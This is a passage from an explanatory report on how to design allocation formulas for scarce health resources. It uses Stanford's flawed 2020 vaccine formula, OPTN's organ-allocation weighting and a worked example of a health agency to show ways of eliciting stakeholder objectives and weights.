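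Lung allocation already uses a score like this, and its weights have needed correction. According to HRSA (2026), the federal agency that oversees the network, OPTN's board made an emergency change to reduce the median distance that lungs travel and to make them easier to place. The earlier weights had probably penalized distance too little.

A boundary with no medical purpose can still have political support. *The local politics of deceased organ donation* (2025) quotes Roger Marshall, a senator from Kansas, complaining that "too many of our organs are leaving" the area. If hospitals or donors would stop cooperating because organs leave the area, their willingness to participate is a constraint. If not, the complaint is a preference that the agency can weigh against others. In a 2012 national survey that Castro cites, 81.7% of respondents wanted their organs to go to the patients in most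 urgent need, wherever in the country those patients lived.

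## What should a designer ask, whom, and in what order?

A designer can fill many of the gaps described so far by asking somebody. But the person who ordered the algorithm may not know the answer, and the person who does may hear about the algorithm too late. Both problems arose at Stanford Medicine, a hospital system in California, when its managers chose which employees would get the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020.

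### Stanford's vaccine formula

Stanford had 5,000 vaccine doses for its first wave. According to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020), only seven of its about 1,300 residents, who are doctors still in training, made the list, though Stanford was asking residents to volunteer for intensive care. The list included senior doctors who were seeing patients by video from home.

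The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) describes a formula that gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48, with the highest scores going first. People wrote its rules by hand, without machine learning. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) and Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* list the inputs:

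- age, with points for the oldest employees (about 65 and over) and the youngest (about 25 and under)
- the prevalence of COVID-19 in the employee's job role and department
- the percentage of positive tests in that role and department
- the role's share of all the COVID-19 tests Stanford had collected
- guidelines from the California Department of Public Health.

The formula worked against residents in two ways. A 29-year-old resident was too old for one age bonus and too young for the other. Residents also rotate between units, so they had no fixed "location" to enter. They said in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020) that this gave them zero points, presumably on the inputs that depended on a department.

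Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, wrote that the formula put most residents and fellows (doctors in specialist training) within the first 10,000 doses. The leaders had not realised that age would keep nearly all of them out of the first wave. Checking the formula against 10,000 doses would have revealed little wrong with it.

The chief residents wrote that the leaders learned of the error on Tuesday 15 December and released the list anyway. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, said the lists were drafts for review that people had taken as final. Residents protested that Friday. Stanford then dropped the formula and asked department heads to name the people at highest risk. By Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received the vaccine.

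Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, trace the fault partly to the objective. The designers had to decide whether to prioritise preventing deaths or preventing infections, and the formula seems to have favoured preventing deaths. It also appears to have ignored how people's work had changed during the pandemic, so a 68-year-old clinician working from home could still look highly exposed. If somebody had asked the leaders which result mattered most, they would have had to choose openly, but they might still have missed the problem with locations. To find that problem, somebody had to ask whom the data left out or watch a resident try to fill in the form.

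Asking who would be in the first 5,000, and whether that was acceptable, would also have exposed the fault, whatever its cause. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have emailed the tool to its staff, asked for their job, age and level of training, and quickly seen the result. Many people could have recognised the problem. Mary Hawn, who chaired the surgery department, was "disturbed and puzzled" by the list. But according to one resident quoted by The Stanford Daily, neither residents nor department chairs had taken part in the decision.

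Other hospitals started from exposure at work. At the University of California, San Francisco, a group of doctors, administrators and experts in ethics and equity gave the same priority to everyone working in COVID-19 units and emergency rooms, including cleaners. Nurses and residents made up just over half of the first 896 employees to get the vaccine. The hospital studied in *Factors Associated With COVID-19 Vaccine Receipt by Health Care Personnel* ranked staff by factors such as exposure to aerosols and time spent in direct patient care. A formula built on the same facts would probably have produced a similar list, so these examples don't prove that committees are better than formulas.

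### Nine questions in order

The sequence below would have caught Stanford's errors at several points.

| Question | Whom to ask | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is being decided, and who has the authority? | The director, lawyers | The answer determines the options and who else to ask |
| 2. What does the resource do, and for whom? | Clinicians, researchers | People cannot value results they don't know about |
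| 3. Which results matter in themselves, and which are only means? | Everyone affected | The formula should score only results that matter in themselves |
| 4. What counts as need? | Recipients, clinicians, officials | A measure of need has to fit those results |
| 5. Which comparisons are hard? | Whoever has authority, after hearing the others | People need a list of results before they can compare them |
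| 6. Which limits are fixed? | Clinic managers, finance staff, lawyers | If limits came first, they would protect existing habits |
| 7. What data exist, and whom do they miss? | Front-line staff, data managers | If data came first, they would tend to choose the objective |
| 8. Which outcome would be unacceptable? | Everyone affected, looking at a draft allocation | It is easier to object to a real list than to a principle |
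| 9. Who can appeal, and when will somebody review the rule? | The director, people refused the resource | The earlier answers show where mistakes are likely |

Questions about data and limits come late so that the team writes down its goal before considering what it can measure. At CarCorp, the car-loan company, the credit scores that the team happened to have ended up defining a good customer. A team that starts with its goal could spend weeks discussing something it cannot measure, but it can at least see when it is substituting something else. Carnegie Mellon University's guide to scoping data science projects uses a similar order, with goals first, then actions, data and analysis.

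Phillips and Bana e Costa (2007), in *Transparent prioritisation, budgeting and resource allocation with multi-criteria decision analysis*, leave operational limits out of their first model. They argue that adding many constraints keeps an organisation spending money on whatever it already does. A designer who began with limits in US kidney allocation might have recorded the old regional boundaries as fixed. Designers still have to add the limits before anyone acts on the plan, or courses will expire in district C.

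Designers can also use a draft allocation to check the principles behind it. In *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols*, Parker, Persad and Peek (2022) argue that the protocol from the US committee advising on COVID-19 vaccines violated the committee's commitments to maximise benefits, promote justice and reduce health inequities. For example, they say the protocol gave priority to too broad a group of health workers and used an age of 75 or over as the only sign of a high risk of death.

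The ninth question is easy to skip once everyone has agreed on a plan. Canada's federal rules on automated decisions require departments to complete an impact questionnaire before using such a system and to tell people how they can challenge a decision.

### Separating ends from means

The third question comes from value-focused thinking, a method developed by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Keeney observes that people usually list their options before considering what they want. Value-focused thinking reverses the order. Keeney's example is air pollution standards, which experts usually compare by parts per million of each pollutant. If they asked the people affected, they would hear about health, visibility and jobs.

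A fundamental objective is something people want for its own sake in a given decision, and a means objective helps to achieve another one. *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists four questions from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly for telling them apart:

- Why does this objective matter?
- What would help to achieve it?
- What exactly does it mean?
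- Is it part of some broader objective?

The first question leads from means to ends, and the second from ends to means. If the health agency's director wants fast delivery, the analyst asks why. If the reason is that expired courses help nobody, fast delivery is a means. Scoring it separately would count the same benefit twice, an error that *Asset Management*, in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, warns against in decisions about pipelines. Whether something is a means or an end depends on the decision, as an online summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking* points out. Speed might reasonably be an end for a manager choosing a delivery company.

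People are bad at listing their own objectives. In *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), 62 business students wrote down what mattered to them in choosing a business school, then ticked the relevant items on a longer list. On average they ticked 13.6 objectives but had thought of only 6.0 of them, and 71% had missed at least one of their own top five. Students who had a week to think about a summer internship they were actually choosing still missed more than half. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 and the ones they had thought of at 7.4. They rated an irrelevant objective added to the list at only 2.9, so they weren't simply approving everything.

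The same thing happened in a real company. Keeney interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software for about an hour each and combined their answers into 39 specific objectives. The average executive had mentioned 36% of them.

Asking people for their objectives a second time helps if the designer makes clear that something is missing from their first list. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, tested six prompts on 295 students who had already listed an average of about 6.4 objectives for an internship.

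| Prompt | Objectives added, on average |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 |
| People usually miss more than half; add any others | 2.77 |
| The same warning, with four categories to consider | 3.56 |
| The same warning; add at least three | 3.08 |
| The same warning; add at least six | 3.90 |
| The same warning; add at least nine | 4.87 |

The added objectives were about as important to the students as the original ones. In another experiment, showing people sample objectives at the start did not help, perhaps because the samples narrowed their thinking. An analyst should therefore let the director write a list alone, then ask for about twice as many objectives. But the students in these experiments were choosing for themselves, and the 2008 paper acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that missing objectives lead to worse decisions. The risk seems clearer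 for a public formula, because anything missing from it has a weight of zero.

### Finding the people to ask

A stakeholder is anyone who decides on, delivers, receives, pays for or is denied the resource. A designer can find them by following a single course of treatment from the budget to the patient, noting who handles it, who could stop it and who goes without. In the health agency, this would lead from the finance office to the warehouse, the clinic manager, the nurse and the people in the waiting room.

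People who are refused the resource are the easiest to overlook because delivery records don't include them. The analyst can draft an allocation and interview a random sample of those just below the cut-off, but this still misses anyone who was never on the list. One Stanford resident argued that a hospital administrator was no more likely to catch COVID-19 than a supermarket cashier, but the hospital's decision didn't cover cashiers. Only the first question, about what is being decided, could lead the analyst to consider them.

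Soft systems methodology, which Peter Checkland and colleagues developed at Lancaster University, is useful when these people disagree about what the problem is. Participants draw a "rich picture" of the situation, including its conflicts, and then write a short definition of the system from each point of view. They use a checklist to identify who benefits or suffers, who does the work, what the system changes, the worldview that makes the change worthwhile, who could shut the system down, and what it has to take as given. They then compare the resulting models with what happens in practice and look for changes that people with different views could accept. For the agency, one definition might be "a system for preventing deaths" and another "a system for helping the least healthy district catch up". Other problem-structuring methods involve mapping the causes and effects in each person's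 reasoning, or working out which combinations of linked decisions are compatible.

Oppla, an online platform for environmental knowledge, describes four ways to learn people's preferences, from least to most interactive: expert analysis, questionnaires, group workshops and individual interviews. More interaction makes people more committed to the process but takes more time and money. Oppla also advises that analysts who use AI should get preferences from the stakeholders themselves, not from the AI.

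For public agencies, Bond and colleagues recommend that each stakeholder list their objectives independently before any group discussion, since hearing other people's ideas can distract them from their own. A resident is also more likely to contradict a department chair in writing than in a meeting. The agency then merges the lists, removes duplicates and sends everyone the result, with a note explaining what happened to each objective they listed.

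### What happens in a decision conference?

In decision conferencing, the main participants meet and a model is built in front of them. Phillips and Bana e Costa trace it to May 1979, when the head of the Westinghouse Elevator Company took a management team of 20 to a consulting firm to choose a design for a factory. The consultants had expected only a few senior managers and were surprised when the whole group agreed within two days.

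A typical conference has an impartial facilitator and no fixed agenda. The group discusses the issues, builds a model, explores its results and agrees on what to do next. In the version for allocating budgets, participants score each option from 0 to 100 on each criterion and judge how much each criterion should count relative to the others. Software combines the scores, divides each option's benefit by its cost and ranks the options. Everyone can see the model on a screen, and when two people disagree about a score, the facilitator can try both figures to see whether the ranking changes. The group considers operational limits when it examines the resulting plan. The decision-makers then take at least two weeks to reflect before deciding.

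The evidence that this works comes largely from the people who run it. Phillips and Bana e Costa draw on work with more than 70 organisations, including eight years of annual reviews at Allergan, a drug company. A 2004 review there identified a costly project with increasingly doubtful benefits, and the company cancelled it about a month later. In 20 of their models, replacing the proposed set of projects with the best set at about the same cost raised the benefit by 30% on average. But the participants scored the benefits themselves, and there was no comparison group to show what the organisations would have achieved without a conference.

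One weakness of the method for public allocation is that it assumes the people who own the problem and their advisers already have all the necessary information. A conference of Stanford's senior managers could have agreed on the same faulty list and trusted it more. Before holding a conference, the agency should therefore interview front-line staff and people likely to be refused, and invite some of them to attend.

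### The health agency's interview

Suppose the health agency's analyst asks the nine questions and gets these answers.

| Subject | Who answers | Answer | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Director | The director sets each district's share, once | Three variables: x, y and z |
| Resource | Doctors | A full course averts cases and deaths at the estimated rates; half a course does nothing | Whole numbers only |
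| Ends | Director | Fewer cases, fewer deaths and fast delivery, but speed matters only because the stock expires | Cases and deaths enter the objective, and speed does not |
| Need | Health officer for C | Poor general health matters because it makes this disease deadlier | No separate term |
| Hard comparison | Director | A death is at least as bad as 50 cases | λ ≥ 50 |
| Limits | Clinic managers | C can give 200 courses before the stock expires; A and B can treat everyone eligible | z ≤ 200 |
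| Data | Nurse in B | The list comes from clinic records and omits 40 eligible seasonal workers | y ≤ 640 |
| Unacceptable outcomes | Everyone, shown a draft | A district with nothing; places going to whoever arrives first | At least 100 courses each; a lottery where there are too few |
| Appeal and review | Director and a patients' group | People left off a list can apply before the lottery; managers report after four weeks | Courses that C cannot use go to A |

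After the health officer's answer about need, the agency can drop a term from the formula, because the estimate of deaths averted already reflects how deadly the disease is in C. If the officer had said that people in poor health deserve priority even when a course helps them no more than it helps others, general health would have been an end in itself, and the agency would have had a real disagreement to settle.

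The specification is now:

maximise (0.20x + 0.06y + 0.10z) + λ(0.005x + 0.02y + 0.015z), for λ ≥ 50

subject to x + y + z ≤ 1,000, with x from 100 to 1,000, y from 100 to 640, z from 100 to 200, all whole numbers.

The solver gives 160 courses to A, 640 to B and 200 to C, which averts about 90 cases and 16.6 deaths. Without the nurse in B, the seasonal workers would have had no chance of treatment and A would have received their 40 courses. Assuming the workers benefit as much as other people in B, including them averts 0.6 more deaths but 5.6 fewer cases. The agency should record, alongside the formula, who gave each answer, why general health has no separate term, how the lottery works, and the dates for appeals and review.

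### When can the questions stop?

The director never gave an exact value for λ, but a lower limit was enough. A sensible rule is to ask only what could change the allocation. Let B(P) be the set of plausible completions of the problem, as before, and let a(c) be the best allocation under completion c. The analyst can stop when

|{a(c) : c ∈ B(P)}| = 1

This resembles Ge and colleagues' test for completeness, but it counts allocations instead of formulations. For each open question, the analyst solves the problem with the most extreme plausible answers and drops the question if the allocation stays the same. Phillips and Bana e Costa report that such checks show that many disagreements in decision conferences do not affect the result. If an exact weight matters, the agency can use a numerical method to obtain it.

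The analyst has to check answers together as well as one at a time. While C can give only 200 courses, A gets 160, so the guaranteed minimum of 100 makes no difference. If C hired enough nurses to treat everyone eligible there, the best plan without a minimum would give B 640 courses, C 360 and A none. Treatment for 100 people in A would then depend on whether the minimum was a firm rule or just a custom.

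The rule should also apply to people, not just to district totals. If A's list omitted 100 people, A would still get 160 courses, but those 100 people would be left out of the lottery.

Finally, an analyst can apply the rule only to questions that somebody has thought of. No one at Stanford could have tested whether a blank location changed the list without first noticing that residents had no location. The analyst should therefore always ask the broad questions about goals, missing people and unacceptable outcomes, and use the rule to decide which follow-up questions are worth asking.

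## How can stated priorities be turned into weights?

The health agency's director was sure that a death is at least as bad as 50 cases, and the analyst needed nothing more precise. When decision-makers can't give such a limit, or have eight outcomes to compare instead of two, analysts have several methods for getting weights from them. The examples below use the original three districts, without the limits from the interview.

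The simplest method is direct rating, in which people score each criterion out of 10 or divide 100 points between the criteria. Suppose the director gives deaths 80 points and cases 20, which makes deaths "four times as important". If the analyst applies these weights to the raw numbers of deaths and cases, λ is 4 and A gets every course. If the analyst first rescales both outcomes so that the lowest district is 0 and the highest is 1, the same weights make λ about 37 and A gets nothing.

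The analyst cannot tell which the director meant, and the director may not know either. Nobody can say how important deaths are compared with cases without knowing how many of each there are. Direct rating works only if everyone has the same amounts in mind, and the question doesn't include any.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting puts the amounts into the question. For the health agency, it would go like this:

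1. The analyst finds the worst and best results among the plans that use all 1,000 courses. These are 76 and 200 for cases averted, and 5 and 18 for deaths averted.
2. The director imagines a plan with the worst result on both, and chooses which one to raise to its best level first. The director picks deaths, and the analyst gives that swing of 13 deaths 100 points.
3. The director rates the other swing against it. Averting 124 more cases seems worth 20 points.
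4. The analyst divides the points by the amounts. A death is worth 100 ÷ 13 = 7.7 points and a case 20 ÷ 124 = 0.16, so λ is about 48.

The weights should change when the range does. If the available plans differed by only one death but still by 124 cases, a director with the same values would give the cases 100 points and the death about 38. Repeating the first answer, 100 for deaths and 20 for cases, would imply a λ of 620. Decision analysts call this mistake range insensitivity.

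The method assumes that each extra averted death is worth as much as the last, and that its worth doesn't depend on how many cases the plan averts. It also takes patience and usually requires an analyst to be present. *A survey-based priority elicitation protocol for community-based resource allocation decisions* (2025) notes that analysts designed such methods for a few well-supported decision-makers, not for large surveys. It concludes that swing weighting may not suit resource allocation problems, and proposes a survey protocol, borrowed from marketing research, that avoids range insensitivity by having people compare options in pairs.

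### Person trade-offs and discrete choices

A person trade-off gives λ almost directly. The analyst asks the director how many cases one programme would have to prevent to be as good as another that prevents 10 deaths. If the director answers 500, λ is 50. The answer is already in the right units, so the analyst doesn't have to rescale it.

The calculation assumes that value rises in proportion to numbers, which the analyst can check by repeating the question with 100 deaths. Some people will refuse to name any number of cases, which is harder to deal with. Dropping them from the results would remove exactly those who think deaths should always come first.

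Discrete choice experiments spare people from producing numbers at all. Each respondent sees a series of pairs of imaginary plans and picks one from each pair. For example, plan 1 averts 200 cases and 5 deaths, and plan 2 averts 76 cases and 18 deaths. Anyone who picks plan 2 is giving up 124 cases to avert 13 deaths, which suggests a λ above about 9.5. The analyst varies the numbers across many pairs, then usually fits a model of this form:

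V = β₁ × cases averted + β₂ × deaths averted

P(plan 2 chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(V₁ − V₂))

V₁ and V₂ are the values of the two plans, and λ is β₂ ÷ β₁. If the estimates were 0.01 for β₁ and 0.4 for β₂, λ would be 40, and the model would predict that 98% of people would choose plan 2 in the example.

The model allows for occasional slips, but it assumes that respondents weigh everything they see. A tired respondent may look only at the deaths column. The basic version also assumes that everyone has the same weights. If half the respondents had a λ of 2 and the other half a λ of 100, the estimate would fit neither group. More elaborate versions allow for such differences. An algorithm can also choose each question based on the previous answers.

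### The analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, derives weights by having people compare criteria in pairs. For each pair, they rate how much more important one criterion is than the other, from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance).

Suppose the director judges averting deaths to be 3 times as important as averting cases and 5 times as important as helping the district in the worst general health. The director also judges averting cases to be 3 times as important as helping that district. The analyst enters these judgements in a table, with the reciprocal of each for the reverse comparison. With three criteria, each weight is the geometric mean of that criterion's row, divided by the sum of the three geometric means.

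| | Deaths | Cases | General health | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.64 |
| Cases | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| General health | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The judgements are slightly inconsistent. If deaths are 3 times as important as cases, and cases 3 times as important as general health, deaths should be 9 times as important as general health, not 5. To measure the inconsistency, the analyst finds the table's largest eigenvalue, m, which would equal the number of criteria, n, if the judgements were perfectly consistent. Here n is 3 and m is 3.039.

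consistency index = (m − n) / (n − 1) = 0.039 / 2 = 0.019

Dividing the consistency index by 0.58, the average index for random judgements about three criteria, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.03. By convention, a ratio up to 0.10 is acceptable, and above that the analyst asks the person to reconsider their judgements. A low ratio shows only that the director's answers agree with each other, since the director could have misunderstood every question in the same way.

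One standard objection is that AHP's scale is arbitrary. People often answer in words, and AHP converts "moderately more important" to 3 and "strongly" to 5. If those words stood for 2 and 3 instead, the weight on deaths would fall from 0.64 to 0.54. The scale also stops at 9. Someone who thinks deaths are 5 times as important as cases, and cases 5 times as important as general health, ought to answer 25 for deaths against general health. Answering 9 instead brings the consistency ratio to 0.10 and gives deaths only about 13 times the weight of general health. Defenders can reply that most people find words easier than numbers, and that the analyst can try other scales to see whether the allocation changes.

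The other famous objection is rank reversal. In its original form, AHP also scores the options against each other, so that their scores on each criterion add up to 1. Suppose the agency uses only cases and deaths, with equal weights. A scores 0.340, B 0.333 and C 0.326, so A comes first. Adding a district E with exactly the same figures as A moves B to first place with 0.276 and C to second with 0.256. A and E tie for last with 0.234, although the case and death figures for A, B and C have not changed.

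Such reversals are not reasonable here, because people in A are no less ill when another district has the same disease. Saaty's supporters argue that reversals can be reasonable in other cases, since a shopper who wants an unusual coat may lose interest on seeing a whole rack of them. Here it is better to score every option on a fixed scale, so that adding an option cannot change the other scores, and to use AHP only for the weights.

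### How the US organ network asked about kidneys

OPTN, the US organ network, took this second approach. In December 2018 its board approved "continuous distribution", a plan to rank the candidates for every organ by a composite score:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Each r is the candidate's rating on one attribute, such as medical urgency, and each w is that attribute's weight. The ratings come from fixed scales. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) describes a draft scale for distance that gives full points up to 50 nautical miles from the donor hospital, 85% at 250 miles and 25% at 500. If distance had a weight of 10, a patient 250 miles away would get 8.5 points, and a patient one mile farther away would get almost as many.

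OPTN ran a public AHP exercise from 27 January to 23 March 2022 to help set the weights for kidney allocation. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 431 people took part. About 65% worked at transplant hospitals, only 10% were patients (mostly transplant recipients and their families), and about 1% were members of the general public.

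Participants compared eight kinds of candidate, which makes 28 pairs. Four days after the exercise opened, OPTN had to clarify the description "a very nearby candidate" because it didn't make clear how far away the other candidate was. OPTN told participants to imagine a very long flight. This fixed the range problem for distance, but other descriptions, such as "an excellent longevity-matched candidate", still left people to guess how many extra years a kidney would last.

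Medically urgent patients, who could no longer get dialysis, ranked first, followed by candidates who are extremely difficult to match biologically. Children and people who had once donated an organ came next, with opinion split on which group should rank higher. Below them were candidates likely to live long with the kidney, and then those who had waited 10 to 15 years. People who needed a kidney after a liver transplant and candidates who lived nearby ranked lowest.

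The weights varied between the six groups of participants. People within each group disagreed too, so many comparisons came out as moderate preferences or near ties. Because hospital staff dominated the overall figures, Larkin also gives a version in which every group counts equally, and warns the committee not to treat the exercise as an opinion poll. Counting the groups equally gives patients more influence, but also lets the handful of people in the smallest group count as much as hundreds of hospital staff.

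Some participants challenged the questions in their comments. One objected to comparing a child with an adult expected to live long after the transplant, since the child would be expected to live longer anyway. Several wanted distance to count for more when the kidney was of lower quality and less likely to survive a long journey. A plain weighted sum cannot express this preference because it gives distance the same weight for every kidney.

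### From weights to outcomes

OPTN's kidney committee used the exercise as a starting point. Temple (2024) explains in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024* that the committee considered the feedback when setting initial weights and added modifiers that raise some weights for certain kinds of donor kidney. It then asked for simulations of the results.

The exercise had asked decision-level questions about which candidate should come first. After seeing the results, the committee instead wrote down outcome-level goals, such as equal access for patients who are easy and hard to match, and researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) searched for weights that would achieve them. This seems a sensible change, because few people can predict what a weight of 15% will do to a waiting list of thousands.

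The effects of weights are hard to predict. The optimised policies gave children a weight of 15%, which improved their access to kidneys, but the median distance those kidneys travelled was about 500 nautical miles. Reducing the weight to about 12% would have cut the median to about 300 nautical miles while keeping children's access at roughly today's level or better. OPTN's committee for child patients worried about lowering their priority, so the kidney committee kept the 15% weight and asked for public comment.

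The second problem concerned patients whose immune systems would reject at least 99.9% of donor kidneys. In simulations, every version of the new policy reduced this group's access. Raising the weight on being hard to match from 7% to 44% helped them, but it also helped patients who were easier to match and already had relatively good access. The researchers solved this by redesigning the rating scale so that points rise steeply for the patients who are hardest to match. No weight would have worked well with the old scale, and the public exercise had covered only weights.

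This kind of search needs a fast simulator. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, cut the time to simulate one year of kidney allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds, using the same underlying model. They ran 50,000 simulations. If each covered one year and they ran one after another, they would take under nine days at the new speed, compared with more than 34 years at the old one. Committee members could explore the results on an interactive website, and the researchers highlighted four policies that balance the goals differently.

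Somebody still has to choose between the four, and making a simulator faster doesn't make it more accurate. The committees suspected that the model used in the earlier rounds overestimated how often hospitals would accept kidneys from far away for children. Critics also dispute the points themselves. *Should the Current Zero HLA ABDR-Mismatch Priority in Kidney Allocation System Continue?* objects that a good match on one tissue marker earns 1 point while a year of waiting earns only 0.1, though its authors think the two affect a transplant's survival about equally.

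The goals also changed in September 2023, when OPTN's board told the committee to reduce the number of donated kidneys that go unused and the number that go to patients out of turn. Until then, the main aim had been to move to a points system with little disruption. Participants in the public exercise had ranked efficient placement last, but they saw it represented only as a short drive from the hospital, and nobody had asked them about unused kidneys.

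### What is in force?

Lungs are the only organ that OPTN allocates by a composite score. The designers of this policy, which took effect on 9 March 2023, also used simulation and optimisation. OPTN's monitoring showed that transplant rates rose and deaths on the waiting list fell, while lungs travelled further. MITRE, a research organisation working for the US health department, summarises these results in its *Final Evaluation Framework and Methodology* (2025) and cautions that they are mostly simple before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may explain part of the improvement.

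In October 2025, the federal agency HRSA linked the new policy to a rise in lungs going to patients out of sequence. The lung committee had little time to model a response, but it found that deaths on the waiting list rose if placement efficiency counted for more than 15% of the score. Its members were unanimously uncomfortable with any immediate change, partly because out-of-sequence allocation was already falling. Still, they voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that 15% and a new distance scale would be the most responsible option if the board insisted. The board then voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight from 10% to 15% and reduce the other weights proportionally (OPTN, 2025).

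The new weights took effect in May 2026 and expire after 12 months unless the board adopts them permanently. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* objects that the board acted before the usual public comment, and reports the committee's fear that more of the most urgent patients could die waiting. HRSA invited comments until 3 July 2026, after the change. A composite score lets the board make emergency corrections easily by changing a few numbers, but this also makes it easy to skip the kind of consultation that produced the original weights.

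Kidneys, livers and hearts have no composite score yet. OPTN paused new work on continuous distribution in July 2025, and HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says the pause will last until OPTN has dealt with out-of-sequence allocation. HRSA did not mention a restart in its August 2026 update, so these organs appear to remain under older rules. *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues, 2025) dates the heart rules to a 2018 revision.

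### Weights from past decisions

An analyst can also infer weights from an organisation's past decisions instead of asking about its priorities. Hasnain, Orgut and Ivy, in *Elicitation of Preference among Multiple Criteria in Food Distribution by Food Banks*, developed a method for this with a food bank that serves 34 counties in North Carolina. Its managers want to give each county food in proportion to need, leave little undistributed and keep transport costs low. These aims conflict because the cheapest way to empty the warehouse is to send most of the food to nearby counties.

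The researchers first wrote an optimisation model that minimises a weighted sum of departures from proportional shares, the cost of holding undistributed food, and transport costs. Given the weights, the model produces a distribution plan. Their algorithm works backwards from a month's actual deliveries to find the weights that would explain them. It needs only past records, which suits a charity whose managers have no time for regular interviews.

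It can also track priorities that change. In November 2017, the food bank had 8.7 million pounds of food, about 2 million more than in July, and shared it less evenly among counties. In October 2018, after Hurricane Florence, deliveries ranged from about 6 to 50 meals per person in need, and the worst-hit counties generally got more. Weights that the managers stated in July would have been a poor guide to either month.

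But Hasnain and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for the hurricane figures. The managers may have cared less about equal shares, or the damaged counties may have needed more food than the usual estimates showed. In the second case, the managers' values had not changed, but an algorithm that used the usual estimates would wrongly infer that they had.

The same thing could happen at the health agency. If it gave every course to A last year, an analyst would infer a λ below 9.33. The director may think a death is no worse than nine cases, but it is also possible that nobody had estimated the deaths, or that A's officials were the best at lobbying. A formula with the inferred weight would repeat last year's allocation in any of these cases, and would make a possible oversight look like deliberate policy. The danger is greatest where past decisions were unfair. An analyst who inferred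 weights from American hospitals' past spending, for instance, could mistake the lower spending on Black patients for something the hospitals wanted.

Hasnain and colleagues suggest a safer use, which is to show managers how their actions compare with the priorities they think they have. The analyst could tell the director that last year's plan implied a death was worth fewer than 10 cases, and ask whether that was the intention. A director who believes the figure should be at least 50 would have found a mistake in last year's allocation.

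## Can an algorithm choose which preference questions to ask?

OPTN's public exercise on kidneys gave everyone the same 28 comparisons. Fixed lists like this grow quickly, because comparing every pair of n options takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, or 105 for 15 options. Many of those questions are unnecessary. For example, if someone thinks a death is worse than 50 cases, there is no need to ask whether it is worse than 20. Adaptive elicitation avoids unnecessary questions by choosing each one based on the person's previous answers.

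### How answers narrow the weights

Suppose the analyst knows only that the director's λ is between 0 and 100, and asks whether averting one death outweighs averting ten cases. If the director says yes, λ is above 10, so B gets 600 courses and C gets 400. If the director says no, the analyst asks whether averting 3 deaths outweighs averting 28 cases. A second no means A gets all 1,000 courses, while a yes means λ is between 9.33 and 10, so B gets 600 and A gets 400. Apart from exact ties, the analyst needs at most two questions.

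Adaptive methods often choose the question that rules out as many of the remaining weights as possible, whichever answer the person gives. Here, that would mean asking about 50 cases, which cuts the range in half. But if the director said no, all three allocations would still be possible. A yes to the question about ten cases rules out only a tenth of the range, yet it settles the allocation. The best question therefore depends on whether the agency wants to know λ or just where to send the courses.

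*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) presents a method for the second kind of problem, in which people need only the best option. It builds on AHP's paired comparisons. After every answer, the method re-ranks the options and asks about the highest-ranked pair the person has not yet compared.

The same idea works with more than two outcomes. Let w be a person's list of weights, and let x and y be the results of two plans. If the person prefers x, then

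w · (x − y) ≥ 0

which means that the weighted total for x is at least as high as the total for y. Each answer cuts the set of possible weights in two and discards one part. With three outcomes, for example, the possible weights form a triangle, and each question draws a straight line across it.

The simplest form of this approach requires every answer to be correct. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) explicitly assumes that the person has one true set of priorities and answers without error. If the director misread a single question, the analyst would permanently discard the true weights.

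### Planning for the worst case

In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) developed a method that allows for mistaken answers and chooses questions to improve the final recommendation. It keeps an uncertainty set of all the weights that fit the answers so far. It then finds each plan's lowest possible value under those weights and recommends the plan whose lowest value is highest.

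The table applies this worst-case criterion to the health agency's four original plans. Both outcomes are scaled from 0 for the worst plan to 1 for the best.

| Plan | Lowest value before any questions | Lowest value if deaths have at least 80% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest cases | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest deaths | 0 | 0.80 |
| Equal coverage | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Worst general health first | 0.31 | 0.31 |

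Before asking any questions, the method recommends equal coverage, which performs moderately under any weights. It switches to the plan with the fewest deaths if the answers show that deaths carry at least 80% of the weight (a λ of about 38 or more).

To choose a question, the method considers every pair of plans and assumes the person will give the least helpful answer. It asks the question that would still let it guarantee the highest value. Planning a whole sequence of questions would take too much computation, so it treats each one as if it were the last. Another version minimises the largest possible regret instead.

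People are most likely to slip when two options are nearly equal, so the method reads a preference for x over y as showing only that

w · (x − y) ≥ −ε

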